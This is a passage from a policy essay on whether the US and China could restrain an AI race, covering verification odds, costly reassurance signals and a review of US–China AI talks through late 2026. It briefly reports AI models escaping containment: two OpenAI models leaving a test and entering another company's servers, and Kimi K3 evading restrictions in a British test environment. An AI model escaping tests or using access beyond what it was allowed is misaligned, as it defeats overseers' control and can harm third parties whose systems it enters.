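An irreversible step does not necessarily rule out restraint. Algorithms have been improving for years, and each improvement makes checking harder but not impossible. Barnett classes the refusal to accept inspections as a reversible problem, though many people regard it as the main obstacle. The United States and the Soviet Union eventually admitted each other's inspectors to nuclear sites. If Barnett is right, governments that wait for relations to improve could end up trusting each other enough to allow inspections only after inspections have stopped working.

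Barnett admits that nobody can tell in advance where the points of no return are, and concludes that governments should act early. That reasoning would apply at any time, so it can't show how urgent action is. It is more convincing for cheap measures, and most of the paper's proposals are fairly cheap: tracking chips and AI capabilities, improving the devices that monitor chips, and exchanging information with China.

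The proposal to keep chip-making concentrated in a few places could have greater drawbacks. It would mean denying equipment to countries that seemed unlikely to accept inspections, and Beijing would find that hard to distinguish from the export controls it already resents. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where researchers have drafted a treaty to halt the development of superintelligence, so they may be more willing than most to accept those drawbacks.

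### How reliable the checks must be

Katzke and Futerman argue that verification could be "far from perfect" because a government in a trust dilemma never needs to be certain of its rival. In the example for Beijing, the leadership needed to be 87% confident of American restraint in the first version and 36% confident in the version where AI was more dangerous.

There is no good estimate of the chance that satellites, inspectors and spies together would find a secret project, so suppose it is 80%. Suppose also that Beijing initially sees a 50% chance that America will cheat, and that the checks never produce a false alarm. In 100 such situations, America would hold back in 50 and cheat in 50. The checks would expose 40 of the cheats and miss 10. If the checks found nothing, 60 situations would remain possible, and America would be holding back in 50 of them. Beijing could therefore be 83%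 confident that America was holding back, which is slightly less than it needs in the first version of the example and far more than it needs in the second.

The detection rate that Beijing needs depends heavily on how suspicious it was to begin with.

| Chance of American cheating, in Beijing's view before any checks | Detection rate needed to reach 87% confidence | Detection rate needed to reach 36% confidence |
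|---|---|---|
| 25% | 54% | None |
| 50% | 85% | None |
| 80% | 96% | 56% |
| 90% | 98% | 81% |

So Katzke and Futerman are right if Beijing thinks AI is very dangerous, or if it is not very suspicious. If it is highly suspicious and only moderately afraid of AI, inspections would have to be nearly perfect. A strong fear of catastrophe can therefore make up for weak inspections.

Several weak methods might add up to a strong one. If satellites, chip records and informants each had a 50% chance of exposing a secret project, and they failed independently, together they would have an 88% chance. Their failures probably wouldn't be independent, because a government that hid a project from satellites would also falsify its records and watch its staff.

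Good checks also discourage cheating. America would have little reason to start a secret project if it preferred mutual restraint and China would probably find the project and resume racing. If Beijing understood this, it would be less suspicious from the start, and the rates in the table would fall.

Late detection could raise the confidence Beijing needs again. The figures in the table apply if Beijing discovers cheating early enough to do as well as if it had raced from the start. In the first version of the example, with an 80% detection rate, Beijing would then need 57% confidence in America before the checks began to accept the agreement, instead of 87%. If Beijing discovered the cheating so late that it could make up only half of what it had lost by holding back, it would need 80%. Discovering the project after America had finished training the model might barely help Beijing.

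Any false accusation of cheating could restart the race. If inspectors wrongly accused an honest country in one year out of ten, the chance of at least one false accusation within five years would be 41%. They could make fewer false accusations by demanding stronger evidence, but they would then miss more real cheating.

Washington would also have to be satisfied that Beijing was holding back, which is harder to check. Chinese analysts can read American building permits, company filings and newspapers, while much of the equivalent information in China is secret or censored. Suppose that checks on America had a 90% chance of finding a secret project and checks on China had a 60% chance, and that each government began by thinking the other was as likely to cheat as not. If the checks found nothing, Beijing would be 91% confident that America was not cheating, and Washington would be 71% confident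 about China. If each government needed to be 87% confident before holding back, only Beijing would do so.

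## Convincing Beijing that an American lead would not be used against it

Inspections might show Beijing that America was holding back, but Beijing would still fear what America might do if it raced and won. Reassurance addresses this fear by convincing a rival that a country won't use its power, now or later, to destroy or subjugate the rival. A Chinese leadership that expected to survive an American victory would have less reason to race, even if it could not inspect any American data centres.

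The example for Beijing gives a rough idea of how much reassurance could matter. Losing to America scored 0.2 in that example, assuming America would then dominate China. Suppose that losing to an America that left China alone would score 0.8. Beijing's trust threshold then depends on how likely it thinks America would be to dominate China after winning.

| Chance of subjugation after an American victory, in Beijing's view | Trust threshold, first version | Trust threshold, more dangerous version |
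|---|---|---|
| 100% | 87% | 36% |
| 75% | 82% | 26% |
| 50% | 73% | 13% |
| 25% | 47% | None |
| 10% | None | None |

"None" means Beijing would hold back even if it were sure America was racing. Fear of catastrophe makes reassurance more effective. In the first version, Beijing has to become fairly confident of American intentions before its threshold falls much. In the more dangerous version, even a Chinese leadership that thought subjugation as likely as not would need very little trust.

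A China that wants to dominate others would still want to win, even if it believed American reassurances. Those reassurances also wouldn't comfort Chinese leaders who worry that America will lose control of its AI, because a government can't promise how a system it can't control will behave.

### Making a promise expensive to break

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) is the most detailed study of how America could reassure its rivals. By restraint, Patell and Guest mean reassuring other countries that America would not threaten their existence, even if it had AI that made this easy. They want to avert a preventive war, in which a rival attacks America before America can gain a decisive advantage. They say much less about racing, though they warn that frightened governments might also develop AI more recklessly to keep up. Much of their analysis still applies to racing, because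 the same fear could lead a government to attack or to race.

Anyone can promise to behave well, so Patell and Guest look for promises that require some sacrifice. They borrow four kinds of signal from international relations research.

| Signal | When America pays | Example with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | A public vow to use powerful AI only in ways that respect other countries' sovereignty |
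| Sunk costs | Now, whatever it does later | Spending on research to make AI systems follow such rules |
| Instalment costs | Later, whatever it does | Continuing to pay for that research every year |
| Reducible costs | Now, but it recovers the cost if it keeps its word | Placing AI chips in another country, which could seize or destroy them |

Sunk costs and instalment costs don't work, because an aggressive America would pay them too. Suppose that dominating China is worth 10 to an aggressive America and nothing to a peaceful one, and that a preventive war would cost either of them 4. A peaceful America would spend up to 4 to avoid the war. An aggressive America would spend up to 14, because avoiding the war would also let it go on to dominate China. So Beijing could learn nothing from any sum that a peaceful America was willing to pay. (The research in the table is an especially weak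 signal, because American companies want AI that follows rules anyway.)

A penalty for breaking the promise works better. If the penalty for dominating China were at least 10, even an aggressive America would gain nothing by doing it. A peaceful America would never incur the penalty. Beijing would have less need to know whether America was aggressive or peaceful, though it still would not know.

A penalty that large is hard to find. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China, especially if they gained from it. Other countries could normally retaliate, but an America with a decisive advantage might not care. Patell and Guest suggest that Congress could help by requiring the president to consult it before any first strike, meaning an attack designed to prevent retaliation. Congress could also demand earlier notice of covert operations. But the Trump administration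 maintained that it did not need congressional approval to bomb Iran's nuclear programme in 2025, so Beijing would have reason to doubt that a consultation rule would stop a determined president.

The chips are a more concrete penalty. America could keep using them remotely while another country held them, which would make it easier to leave them there indefinitely. America might try to recover them by force, but it would have to attack the country holding them at the same time as it attacked China, before anyone could destroy them. The main difficulty is deciding how many chips to hand over, because losing them would have to outweigh the gains from dominating China, and that would probably take far more chips than Congress would accept.

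### Why today's promises might not last

One problem with all of these signals is the power shift. America would make its promise now but would have to keep it after AI had made it much stronger. A deposit of $100 billion is a serious sum today, but it might be trivial to a country whose economy AI had transformed. Good behaviour today is also weak evidence of how America would behave once nobody could resist it.

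The type shift problem is that American intentions could change. A new president might have different aims, and the same president might become more ambitious as domination became possible. In Patell and Guest's model, a rival refrains from preventive war only if

chance that a peaceful America turns aggressive ≤ cost of the war ÷ cost of being subjugated

If being subjugated is ten times as bad as fighting, Beijing can tolerate at most a 10% chance of subjugation before fighting becomes the better choice. America's withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 would give Beijing little reason to believe the risk is that low over several presidencies.

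Reassurance strong enough to prevent a war might not prevent racing. War with America would be disastrous for China, whereas speeding up its AI companies would be a much less drastic step, so Beijing might take it on a much smaller suspicion. But racing also offers less protection to a country that is behind, and leaders who fear catastrophe must weigh the risk that racing would contribute to one. In the example for Beijing, the leadership would hold back even if America raced, provided it put the chance of subjugation below about 13% in the first version, or 33% in the more dangerous one.

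### Taking the option away

America could avoid the problem of changing intentions by making domination impossible, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. It might build AI that lacks the abilities needed to dominate others, such as designing revolutionary weapons or carrying out devastating cyberattacks. Or it might build AI that has these abilities but refuses to use them, even when its operators order it to.

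Nobody knows how to do either reliably. Users often get AI systems to do things their developers tried to prevent. An AI that refused to design weapons could still make scientific discoveries that people turned into weapons, and it might help build a successor that did not refuse. Beijing would also need to know that America had no other, hidden AI, which raises all the difficulties of inspection again.

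For a guarantee to last from one generation of AI to the next, developers would have to build systems whose goals people could not easily change. But people may need to change an AI's goals if something goes wrong, so the strongest protection against American domination could increase the risk of losing control of AI. Chinese leaders who feared both might not welcome such a guarantee.

Limits on weapons might be easier to design than limits on AI. "Active shields" are weapons that can fire only after an enemy has attacked. Their sensors would have to resist deception by the enemy, who might want to keep the weapons locked, and by their owner, who might want to fake an attack. They would also have to make up a large part of the American arsenal, or America could attack with its other weapons. A simpler version is a missile that disables itself when it enters Chinese airspace. It would only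 need to detect its own location, but it couldn't deter China because it couldn't strike Chinese territory.

Under a third proposal, an American first strike would automatically disable something America valued, such as the power supply to its military data centres. Patell and Guest find a partial precedent in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which United Nations sanctions would return automatically after a complaint unless the Security Council voted otherwise. A false alarm could be disastrous, and they think America is very unlikely to agree to anything like this today.

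### When reassurance could succeed

Patell and Guest concede that their measures would probably not be enough if Beijing were sure that America would gain a decisive advantage and wanted to use it to destroy China's government. They think a rival is more likely to be unsure whether such an advantage is possible, whether America will get it, and whether America would use it that way. If Beijing put these chances at 50%, 50% and 40%, it would see a 10% chance of subjugation. A signal that halved the last figure would reduce the total to 5%. America's promise not to use its lead against China might not have to last forever if Beijing expected to catch up.

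This is a reasonable account of a government that is worried but not convinced, but it is less encouraging about the China in Aschenbrenner's argument, whose leaders already are. Reassuring Beijing would be hardest when the pressure to race was greatest, which is a reason to begin early.

For the near term, Patell and Guest propose several weak measures that together might help reassure Beijing. American companies could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their AI should behave. The government could appoint officials with a record of caution about using force. It could also stop hiding AI weapons in the most secret class of Pentagon programme, which only a few members of Congress and their staff are told about. Regular talks would help with the type shift problem, because Beijing could keep checking whether American aims had changed. Patell and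 Guest warn that some of these steps could backfire, because Beijing might take new rules for AI weapons as a sign that America was about to have some, which could speed up the competition in AI.

None of this would be very convincing if officials kept describing AI as a race for global dominance, or if the head of a leading AI company hoped for an "eternal 1991". A government's reputation affects whether others believe its promises, so changing what it says about its aims is probably the easiest first step.

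### Small steps that carry some risk

Two governments that distrust each other could build trust before making any promise about superintelligence. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, the political scientist Andrew Kydd (2000) argues that states can do this through costly signals if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks to cooperate. Both kinds of state lose if a rival exploits their cooperation, but an untrustworthy state also gives up the chance to exploit its rival, so it has more to lose by cooperating.

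Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, set out a version of Kydd's model with two rounds. The first has to matter enough that a hostile state would rather cheat at once than wait for a bigger opportunity. It must not matter so much that a peaceful state is afraid to cooperate. Let t be the chance that the rival is peaceful, as each side sees it, where t is below one half. With the payoffs that Yoder and Haynes used, a first step separates peaceful states from hostile ones if its value, as a share of what is at stake later, is between

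2t and 2t ÷ (1 − 2t)

When trust is one in three, the first step works if it is worth between 67% and 200% of the later stakes. When trust is one in ten, it must be worth between 20% and 25%. Some step would always work, which is why Kydd could write in a later book that peaceful states can reassure each other "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with". But the margin for error shrinks as trust falls.

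Kydd applies the theory to Mikhail Gorbachev, whose concessions helped end the Cold War. In 1987 Gorbachev signed a treaty on medium-range missiles under which the Soviet Union destroyed about twice as many as America did. A year later he announced that he would cut Soviet forces by half a million troops without asking for anything in return. Soviet troops left Afghanistan by February 1989, and later that year Gorbachev let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall. A leader planning to attack Western Europe would have had increasingly strong reasons not to take these steps.

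Gorbachev was also hiding an enormous biological weapons programme at the time. His concessions were good evidence about Soviet intentions in Europe, but not about everything else the Soviets were doing. They are an awkward example to offer the Chinese Communist Party, because the Soviet state collapsed soon after he made them.

Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, almost all of them undergraduates, who played for small sums of money. The computer gave each player either peaceful or hostile incentives and told them how likely their partner was to be peaceful. As the model predicts, cooperation was better evidence of peaceful incentives when the first round's stakes were higher. Peaceful players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative moves when those stakes were lowest, compared with nearly 85% when they were highest. Pairs of peaceful players were most likely to end up cooperating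 when the first-round stakes were intermediate. But when players were told their partner had a one-in-three chance of being peaceful, peaceful pairs still failed to cooperate 60 to 80% of the time, even at stakes where the model predicted they would succeed. So initial distrust seems to hinder cooperation more than Kydd allowed.

AI also makes it harder to keep the first step small. A hostile America that expected a decisive advantage later could pass up many smaller gains while it waited. A first step worth a fifth of China's survival would not be small. Yoder and Haynes cite newer models in which states can reassure each other even as power shifts, but reassurance would still be easier to start while the American lead was modest.

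As a possible first step, Washington could tell Beijing about some of the software flaws that the best American AI models find in systems used by Chinese hospitals and power stations. Doing so would give up some means of attacking those systems, which would be a greater loss to a United States that planned to attack them than to one that only wanted safety. Beijing might suspect that Washington was keeping the most useful flaws for itself, but it could check that the ones it received were real. The disclosures would address Chinese officials' reported fear of Mythos.

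### Whether an aggressor would exploit it

Offensive realists, who think states must assume the worst about one another, would call all this naive. They think a hostile China would accept every concession, behave well while it was weak, and strike when it was ready. Patell and Guest reply that reassurance is meant to benefit America, which would suffer terribly in a war with China even if it won. During the Cold War, America sometimes designed its nuclear forces to keep the peace with the Soviet Union rather than to win a war against it.

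Glaser (2024), in *Fear Factor*, explains that the usual advice is to deter a greedy state, but that an insecure state is a harder problem because of the security dilemma. Anyone who argues that fear would make China race is treating it as an insecure state, so they can't also dismiss reassurance by calling China simply an aggressor, which would race for other reasons. China could be both frightened and ambitious, as Tong Zhao suggests in explaining its nuclear build-up, in which case reassurance would remove only one of its two motives.

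How much an aggressive China could gain from an American attempt to reassure it depends on the measure America chooses. If America gave up the ability to destroy the Chinese government, China would gain security but no new weapons. If America placed a large share of its best chips abroad, China might catch up sooner or put pressure on the country that held them. With Kydd's small steps, a country can stop after a bad response, having lost little.

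Beijing could also exploit America's wish to reassure it and extract other promises. Patell and Guest want commitments to cover only reasonable demands, such as respect for sovereignty, but China claims Taiwan as part of its territory and might argue that defending the island violated Chinese sovereignty. A narrower promise would be safer. For example, America could promise not to use AI to disarm China's nuclear forces or overthrow its government unless China attacked first.

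A conditional promise of this kind would also make American threats more effective. Leaders who expect America to destroy them whatever they do have no reason to give in to a threat, but they might give in if they believe that America will leave them alone when they comply.

### Whether each side sees that it looks threatening

Governments will reassure a rival only if they realise that they frighten it. In *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma* (2024), Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek tested this with an experiment on members of the public in China and the United States. They found evidence in both countries of the thinking behind a security dilemma, in which people see their own side's measures as defensive and fail to recognise how the other side sees them. The pattern was especially strong among the Chinese participants.

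Asking people to consider the other country's point of view changed which policies they favoured, but often towards escalation instead of cooperation. One possible reason is that a person who imagines how a frightened rival thinks may conclude that the rival is about to do something dangerous. In *Perceiving a Competitor*, a study for the US Army War College, Abbe (2026) similarly warns that taking an adversary's perspective can make matters worse when people already feel threatened. Abbe recommends looking for evidence that would test one's assumptions about the other side instead of relying on imagination.

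Bell and Quek (2025), in *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, ran parallel survey experiments in the United States and China in early 2020 and mid-2023. They reminded people of four things that might calm them: that defensive weapons can look different from offensive ones, that the two economies depend on each other, that both countries have nuclear weapons, and that each side's fear increases the other's. None easily reduced the sense of threat.

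These results are discouraging for anyone who hopes better explanations will reassure Beijing. But the researchers tested only reminders and changes of perspective, so they did not show that American concessions would fail. They also studied ordinary people rather than policymakers. Kertzer's review of 162 pairs of experimental results found that political scientists exaggerate the differences between elites and the public, though few experimenters have had access to anyone like a Politburo member. In an experiment on judging an adversary's resolve, Kertzer and three colleagues found that groups changed their minds less than individuals did after receiving new information. If judgements of peaceful intentions work the same way, a committee in Beijing might need more convincing than its individual members would.

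American officials could easily overestimate how reassuring they are. If they regard export controls as purely defensive, they will see a small relaxation as generous. Beijing may see it as a slightly weaker attempt at containment.

### What Beijing could show Washington

Patell and Guest leave open how reassurance would work if both countries offered it. China is behind, so promising not to exploit a lead would require it to give up little today. Washington has more immediate worries, such as whether China would use an American pause to catch up or has a secret state project.

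In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Xiao Qian (2025), a scholar at Tsinghua University, describes the AI competition as a security dilemma and reports that China sees American controls as an effort to contain it. Xiao wants each country to stop treating the contest as a struggle for existence, state which areas national security puts off limits, and avoid continually adding to them. The two countries should also keep official channels open during crises and work together on AI safety in less sensitive areas. These are sensible proposals, but a hostile China could adopt most of them while giving up very little, so Washington would learn little about Chinese intentions if it did.

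Washington would learn more about China's intentions if Beijing withdrew the state-backed hackers who have gained lasting access to American critical infrastructure. American agencies described one such campaign, known as Volt Typhoon, in 2024. By withdrawing, China would give up a valuable weapon if it planned to sabotage those systems in a war, but only some of its ability to retaliate if it merely feared attack. American investigators could confirm at least part of the withdrawal, although they could not be sure of finding every intruder. The United States could naturally offer help repairing Chinese systems in return.

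China could also limit its own most capable models before their release and let outsiders confirm this, though it would give up some progress while trying to catch up. Placing chips in a third country would be a stronger signal from China than from America, because China has fewer to spare. But it would conflict with Xi's demand for technology that foreigners cannot interfere with, so Beijing would probably refuse, whatever its intentions.

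Chinese promises raise different doubts from American ones. China has no independent legislature or press to punish leaders who break their word, and outsiders know little about how those leaders make decisions. But Xi does not face an election, so Washington has less reason to fear a sudden change in China's intentions. Beijing can learn a good deal about the present American government's intentions, but much less about those of the next one.

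## Judging what the US–China talks have achieved

The American and Chinese governments have talked about AI on and off since 2024, and the subject came up at all three meetings between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in 2026. The talks bear on premise 3, that Beijing cannot count on American restraint. But two governments can hold many friendly meetings without either learning whether the other would hold back, so it matters what they agreed to do.

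### Five grades of agreement

An agreement can tell a suspicious rival a great deal or almost nothing. From weakest to strongest, talks can produce:

1. Talk. Officials exchange views and may agree to meet again.
2. An agreed principle. Both governments endorse the same statement, but neither has to change what it is doing.
3. A channel. The governments set up a way to reach each other quickly, which takes staff and procedures.
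4. A checkable limit. Both promise not to do something, and each can find out whether the other is doing it.
5. A costly limit. Each can check the other, and both give up a capability that they wanted.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty qualifies for the fifth grade. Moscow would have had to give up a good deal to comply with the ban on biological weapons, but the ban does not qualify even for the fourth grade because nobody could check compliance. On AI, the two governments have not got past the third.

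| Meeting | Main result on AI | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | An exchange of views | Talk |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Agreed principle |
| Beijing, May 2026 | A decision to start a dialogue | Talk |
| Washington, September 2026 | The dialogue, and a plan for a channel to report AI incidents | Channel, on paper |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans should be involved in major military action | Agreed principle |

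### Geneva and Lima

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after President Joe Biden and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI. They issued no joint statement. The Americans said they had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions. No second round followed before Biden left office.

The statement on nuclear weapons was a better result. When Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, both governments announced that they had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use such weapons. The two governments agreed on this danger of AI even though Beijing had suspended separate talks on nuclear arms control that July, in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan.

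But the two countries gave up very little by making this promise. The United States had announced the same policy for its own weapons in 2022, and there was no sign that China wanted to let a machine launch its missiles. Neither could check the other's compliance, because doing so would require inspecting the software and procedures of a nuclear command system, which no nuclear power would allow. The promise also leaves AI a large role, since an AI system could still filter which warnings reach a leader, who might then have a few minutes to accept or reject its advice.

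The statement took more than a year to negotiate, which is about as long as the American lead in AI by some estimates. A promise that required either country to give something up would presumably take longer.

### From Beijing to Washington

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. During the visit, Trump and China's leader agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, from CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University.

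Analysts in the two countries differed more in tone than in substance, and none of those cited here thought the summit had imposed any limits. Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) published an assessment that the summit had helped bring AI into a "more pragmatic framework" and that long-term prospects for cooperation were promising. In *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), the conservative Heritage Foundation in Washington found few major new deals and expected future meetings to manage tensions without resolving core conflicts. In *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a DigiChina forum run from Stanford University, specialists discussed the "uncertain promise" of the new channels.

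By July the planned talks were causing suspicion. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators thought the Trump administration wanted talks because it feared that China, which had just formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, was gaining the upper hand. American sceptics similarly see Chinese warnings about AI as a ploy by the side that is behind. If each government takes the other's interest in talks as a sign of weakness, it may conclude that it should keep racing.

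The talks also moved to American and Chinese economic officials, who discussed a channel for AI concerns on 20 September while preparing for Xi's visit to Washington, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China as officials set stage* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that four days later China's commerce ministry called this the two countries' first dialogue on AI under their trade consultations. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American effort.

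This has some advantages, since Bessent and his Chinese counterpart, Vice Premier He Lifeng, meet often and have real bargaining power. But a trade negotiator can give up progress on AI safety in return for soybean purchases or chip licences, and a quarrel over tariffs could end the AI talks as well. People who negotiate tariffs may also know little about how a model escapes from a test environment.

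### Two versions of the September agreement

The White House and the Chinese State Council announced the results of the Washington summit in nearly identical texts, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Each describes a dialogue on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The few differences between the texts matter more when read alongside what officials and state media added.

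| | American version | Chinese version |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super Intelligence" | "AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents to report | Undefined; American negotiators had proposed threats to national security | Undefined; an account linked to state television stressed loss of control |
| Role of other countries | No drift towards global governance | A central role for the United Nations |

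The White House claimed that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", its own name for all AI. Yet the State Council still used "AI", as did Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). Perhaps Beijing thought the new name was only a courtesy for conversations with Trump. Still, this agreement should have been easier to keep than most, and the two governments' announcements already conflicted on it. The name could also cause trouble later, because a limit on "super intelligence" would apply to every chatbot under the White House's definition but to no existing system under the usual technical one.

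The US and China also disagree about who should govern AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). On 28 September the Chinese foreign ministry said it was willing to keep talking to Washington but wanted the UN at the centre of a global system, according to Xinhua's Japanese service. The two countries could still agree to limit their own AI without a global body, as the US and the Soviet Union once limited their missile defences.

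In May, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) described a relationship built on "fairness and reciprocity". By late September, the Chinese foreign ministry's version was "respect, fairness and reciprocity". In Chinese diplomacy, respect usually includes accepting the Communist Party's right to rule, so Beijing may have added the word to ask Washington to promise that acceptance, the reassurance it most wants.

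### What the incident channel could do

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". The comparison suggests both the channel's value and its limits. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 and used it during the Arab–Israeli war of 1967, but they kept building missiles.

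A US–China channel for AI could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a test and entered another company's servers. If they had entered the network of a Chinese power company instead, Beijing might have taken it for an American attack. A prompt warning could have prevented retaliation. But an American attacker could send the same warning as an excuse, so Beijing would want evidence, such as records of what the models had done. Those records might reveal how good the models were at hacking and which defences they could get past. Inspections raise a similar problem, because the evidence that a country has done nothing wrong can also expose its other secrets.

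For this reason, reporting a serious failure would be better evidence of good faith than agreeing to the channel. A government that reported an escape nobody else had noticed would embarrass one of its own companies and give its rival useful information. The July escape and the Chinese model Kimi K3's evasion of restrictions in a British test environment in August would both be good test cases, but the two governments have not said whether either would count as an incident. By 17 November they had not explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

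The most detailed proposal for filling these gaps came from China. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will the November US–China AI dialogue discuss?"), by Yuyuan Tantian, the account linked to state television, cited someone involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side. This person said that time had been very short in September, so the two countries planned to take up specific problems in November. The article suggested that they first define a major risk and decide which kinds of model behaviour amount to a serious loss of control. They would then agree on which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what should happen to a government that failed to report. The article also called for China to take a full part in discussions of AI and for more countries to have a voice.

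This plan is more demanding than anything the governments have announced. Penalties for failing to report would bring the channel close to a checkable limit, although the two sides would be promising to share information rather than to restrain AI. The plan also makes escaping models central to the talks, which is hard to explain if Chinese concern is only about censorship. But it comes from an unsigned article on a state-linked account, which is not an offer, and whoever wrote it could have floated a demanding idea knowing that Washington was unlikely to accept it.

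Analysts who spoke to ABC News after the summit expected only modest steps. In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, who helped edit the collection on the AGI race discussed earlier, said that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe but also prize AI as a way to compete. She said this makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". The September agreement fits her view, since neither a dialogue nor a channel requires either government to compete less.

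### Whether the November round took place

By early December, neither government seemed to have announced that the promised round had taken place or been cancelled. On 8 October, a Bloomberg reporter had asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the first meeting would be and whether senior officials would attend. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, suggested asking the department in charge, according to the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn.

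American officials gave different impressions of the talks on 10 November. Bessent said the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and he expected the two countries to exchange ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Secretary of State Marco Rubio said there had been conversations "at a technical level" but nothing to announce. IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026) quotes him calling the matter "a work in progress".

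On 24 November, five days after the summit, the Chinese news site Caixin published Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What should the US–China AI dialogue discuss next?"), which still described the round as due that month. The article proposed that the governments turn to what developers must do before they release a system.

Washington's wording, "by November", could let it count Rubio's technical conversations as the promised exchange, whereas Beijing's "in November" would require a meeting that month. Officials may also have met privately, which can allow franker discussion, but any such meeting has produced nothing that either government wanted to publish. A late meeting matters more here than in most negotiations because it was one of the few definite things the two governments had promised each other.

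### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Trump said afterwards that he and Xi wanted to work together on rules for AI safety, according to News Made Clear's *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement to establish guardrails but does not describe any. It adds that Trump and Xi discussed superintelligence with great interest without going into what the word meant.

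The Chinese official account is more restrained. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that the two countries agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability" between them. On AI, Xinhua's Russian-language account reports Xi as saying that they should coordinate more, prevent risks and keep AI under human control. That was Xi's view of what they should do, and he had said much the same in July and September. It would be progress if the action plan included AI, with dates and duties.

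The most specific result was Bessent's statement to CNBC the next day that both leaders wanted humans involved in military decisions that use AI. He called this one of the main achievements of the trip, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. The reported agreement covers far more than the Lima statement, which applied only to nuclear weapons. But it may demand less of the humans, since a person can be involved in a decision without controlling it. Bessent also referred both to "any military decisions" and to "major" military actions, and the second would leave many decisions to machines. A remark in an interview is also weaker evidence of an agreement than the Lima statement, which both governments published in matching words.

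None of this addresses the development of more powerful AI. A country could put a human in charge of all its weapons and still race to build superintelligence. In the same interview, Bessent said American labs needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue involves no commitment to slow AI development.

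EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that, on the same day, Trump also told the assembled leaders that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI. This doesn't quite contradict his remark about working with Xi on safety rules, because he could reject rules made by an international body and still accept some made between the two countries. He had moved a little since September, when he was reluctant to add any guardrails in case they made America lose its lead. But a Chinese official wondering whether America would ever hold back would find support for either answer in what Trump said that day.

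Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies can rent. In *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), analysts told CNA that the curbs would test the thaw between the two countries. The timing could suggest to Beijing that Washington wanted both safety talks and a permanent lead.

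### How much Beijing should have learned

The talks have moved from complaints in Geneva to a planned hotline in just over two years. But an agreement is evidence of restraint only if a government determined to race would have been less likely to sign it.

Suppose Beijing thought there was a 20% chance that America would hold back. An America set on racing would probably agree to a hotline almost as readily as one that wanted restraint, say 90% as often, so the agreement should raise Beijing's confidence only to 22%. If a racing America would accept a demanding limit only a fifth as often as a restrained America, accepting it would raise Beijing's confidence to 56%. In the more dangerous version of the example, where Beijing's trust threshold is 36%, the demanding limit would be enough to make Beijing hold back and the hotline would not. The same reasoning applies to what Washington can learn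 from Chinese signatures.

The talks could still have indirect benefits. A shared definition of serious loss of control would help anyone who later drafted a limit, and officials who have dealt with a small incident together may trust each other more in a large one. The Lima statement is also modest evidence that even rivals this hostile can agree on something about AI.

But we can't tell from the record whether China would race against an America that had stopped, because neither government has offered to stop. China has neither agreed nor refused to give up capability in return for American restraint. In September the heads of two American companies announced that they were slowing down, according to ABC News, but this didn't test how China would respond to an American stop, because the American government had promised nothing and outsiders could not easily check whether the companies had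 slowed. Two months later, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, which would have given Beijing little reason to believe that a slowdown was under way.

One detail of Bessent's interview suggests that Beijing will sometimes accept weaker AI to pursue another goal. Bessent said Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's H200 chips with a licence but had ordered few of them because China was trying to build its own. If this is right, China is giving up computing power now to depend less on America later, rather than for safety, and the United States does not have to give up anything in return.

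Trump and Xi are due to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Tariffs are the main business left over from Shenzhen.

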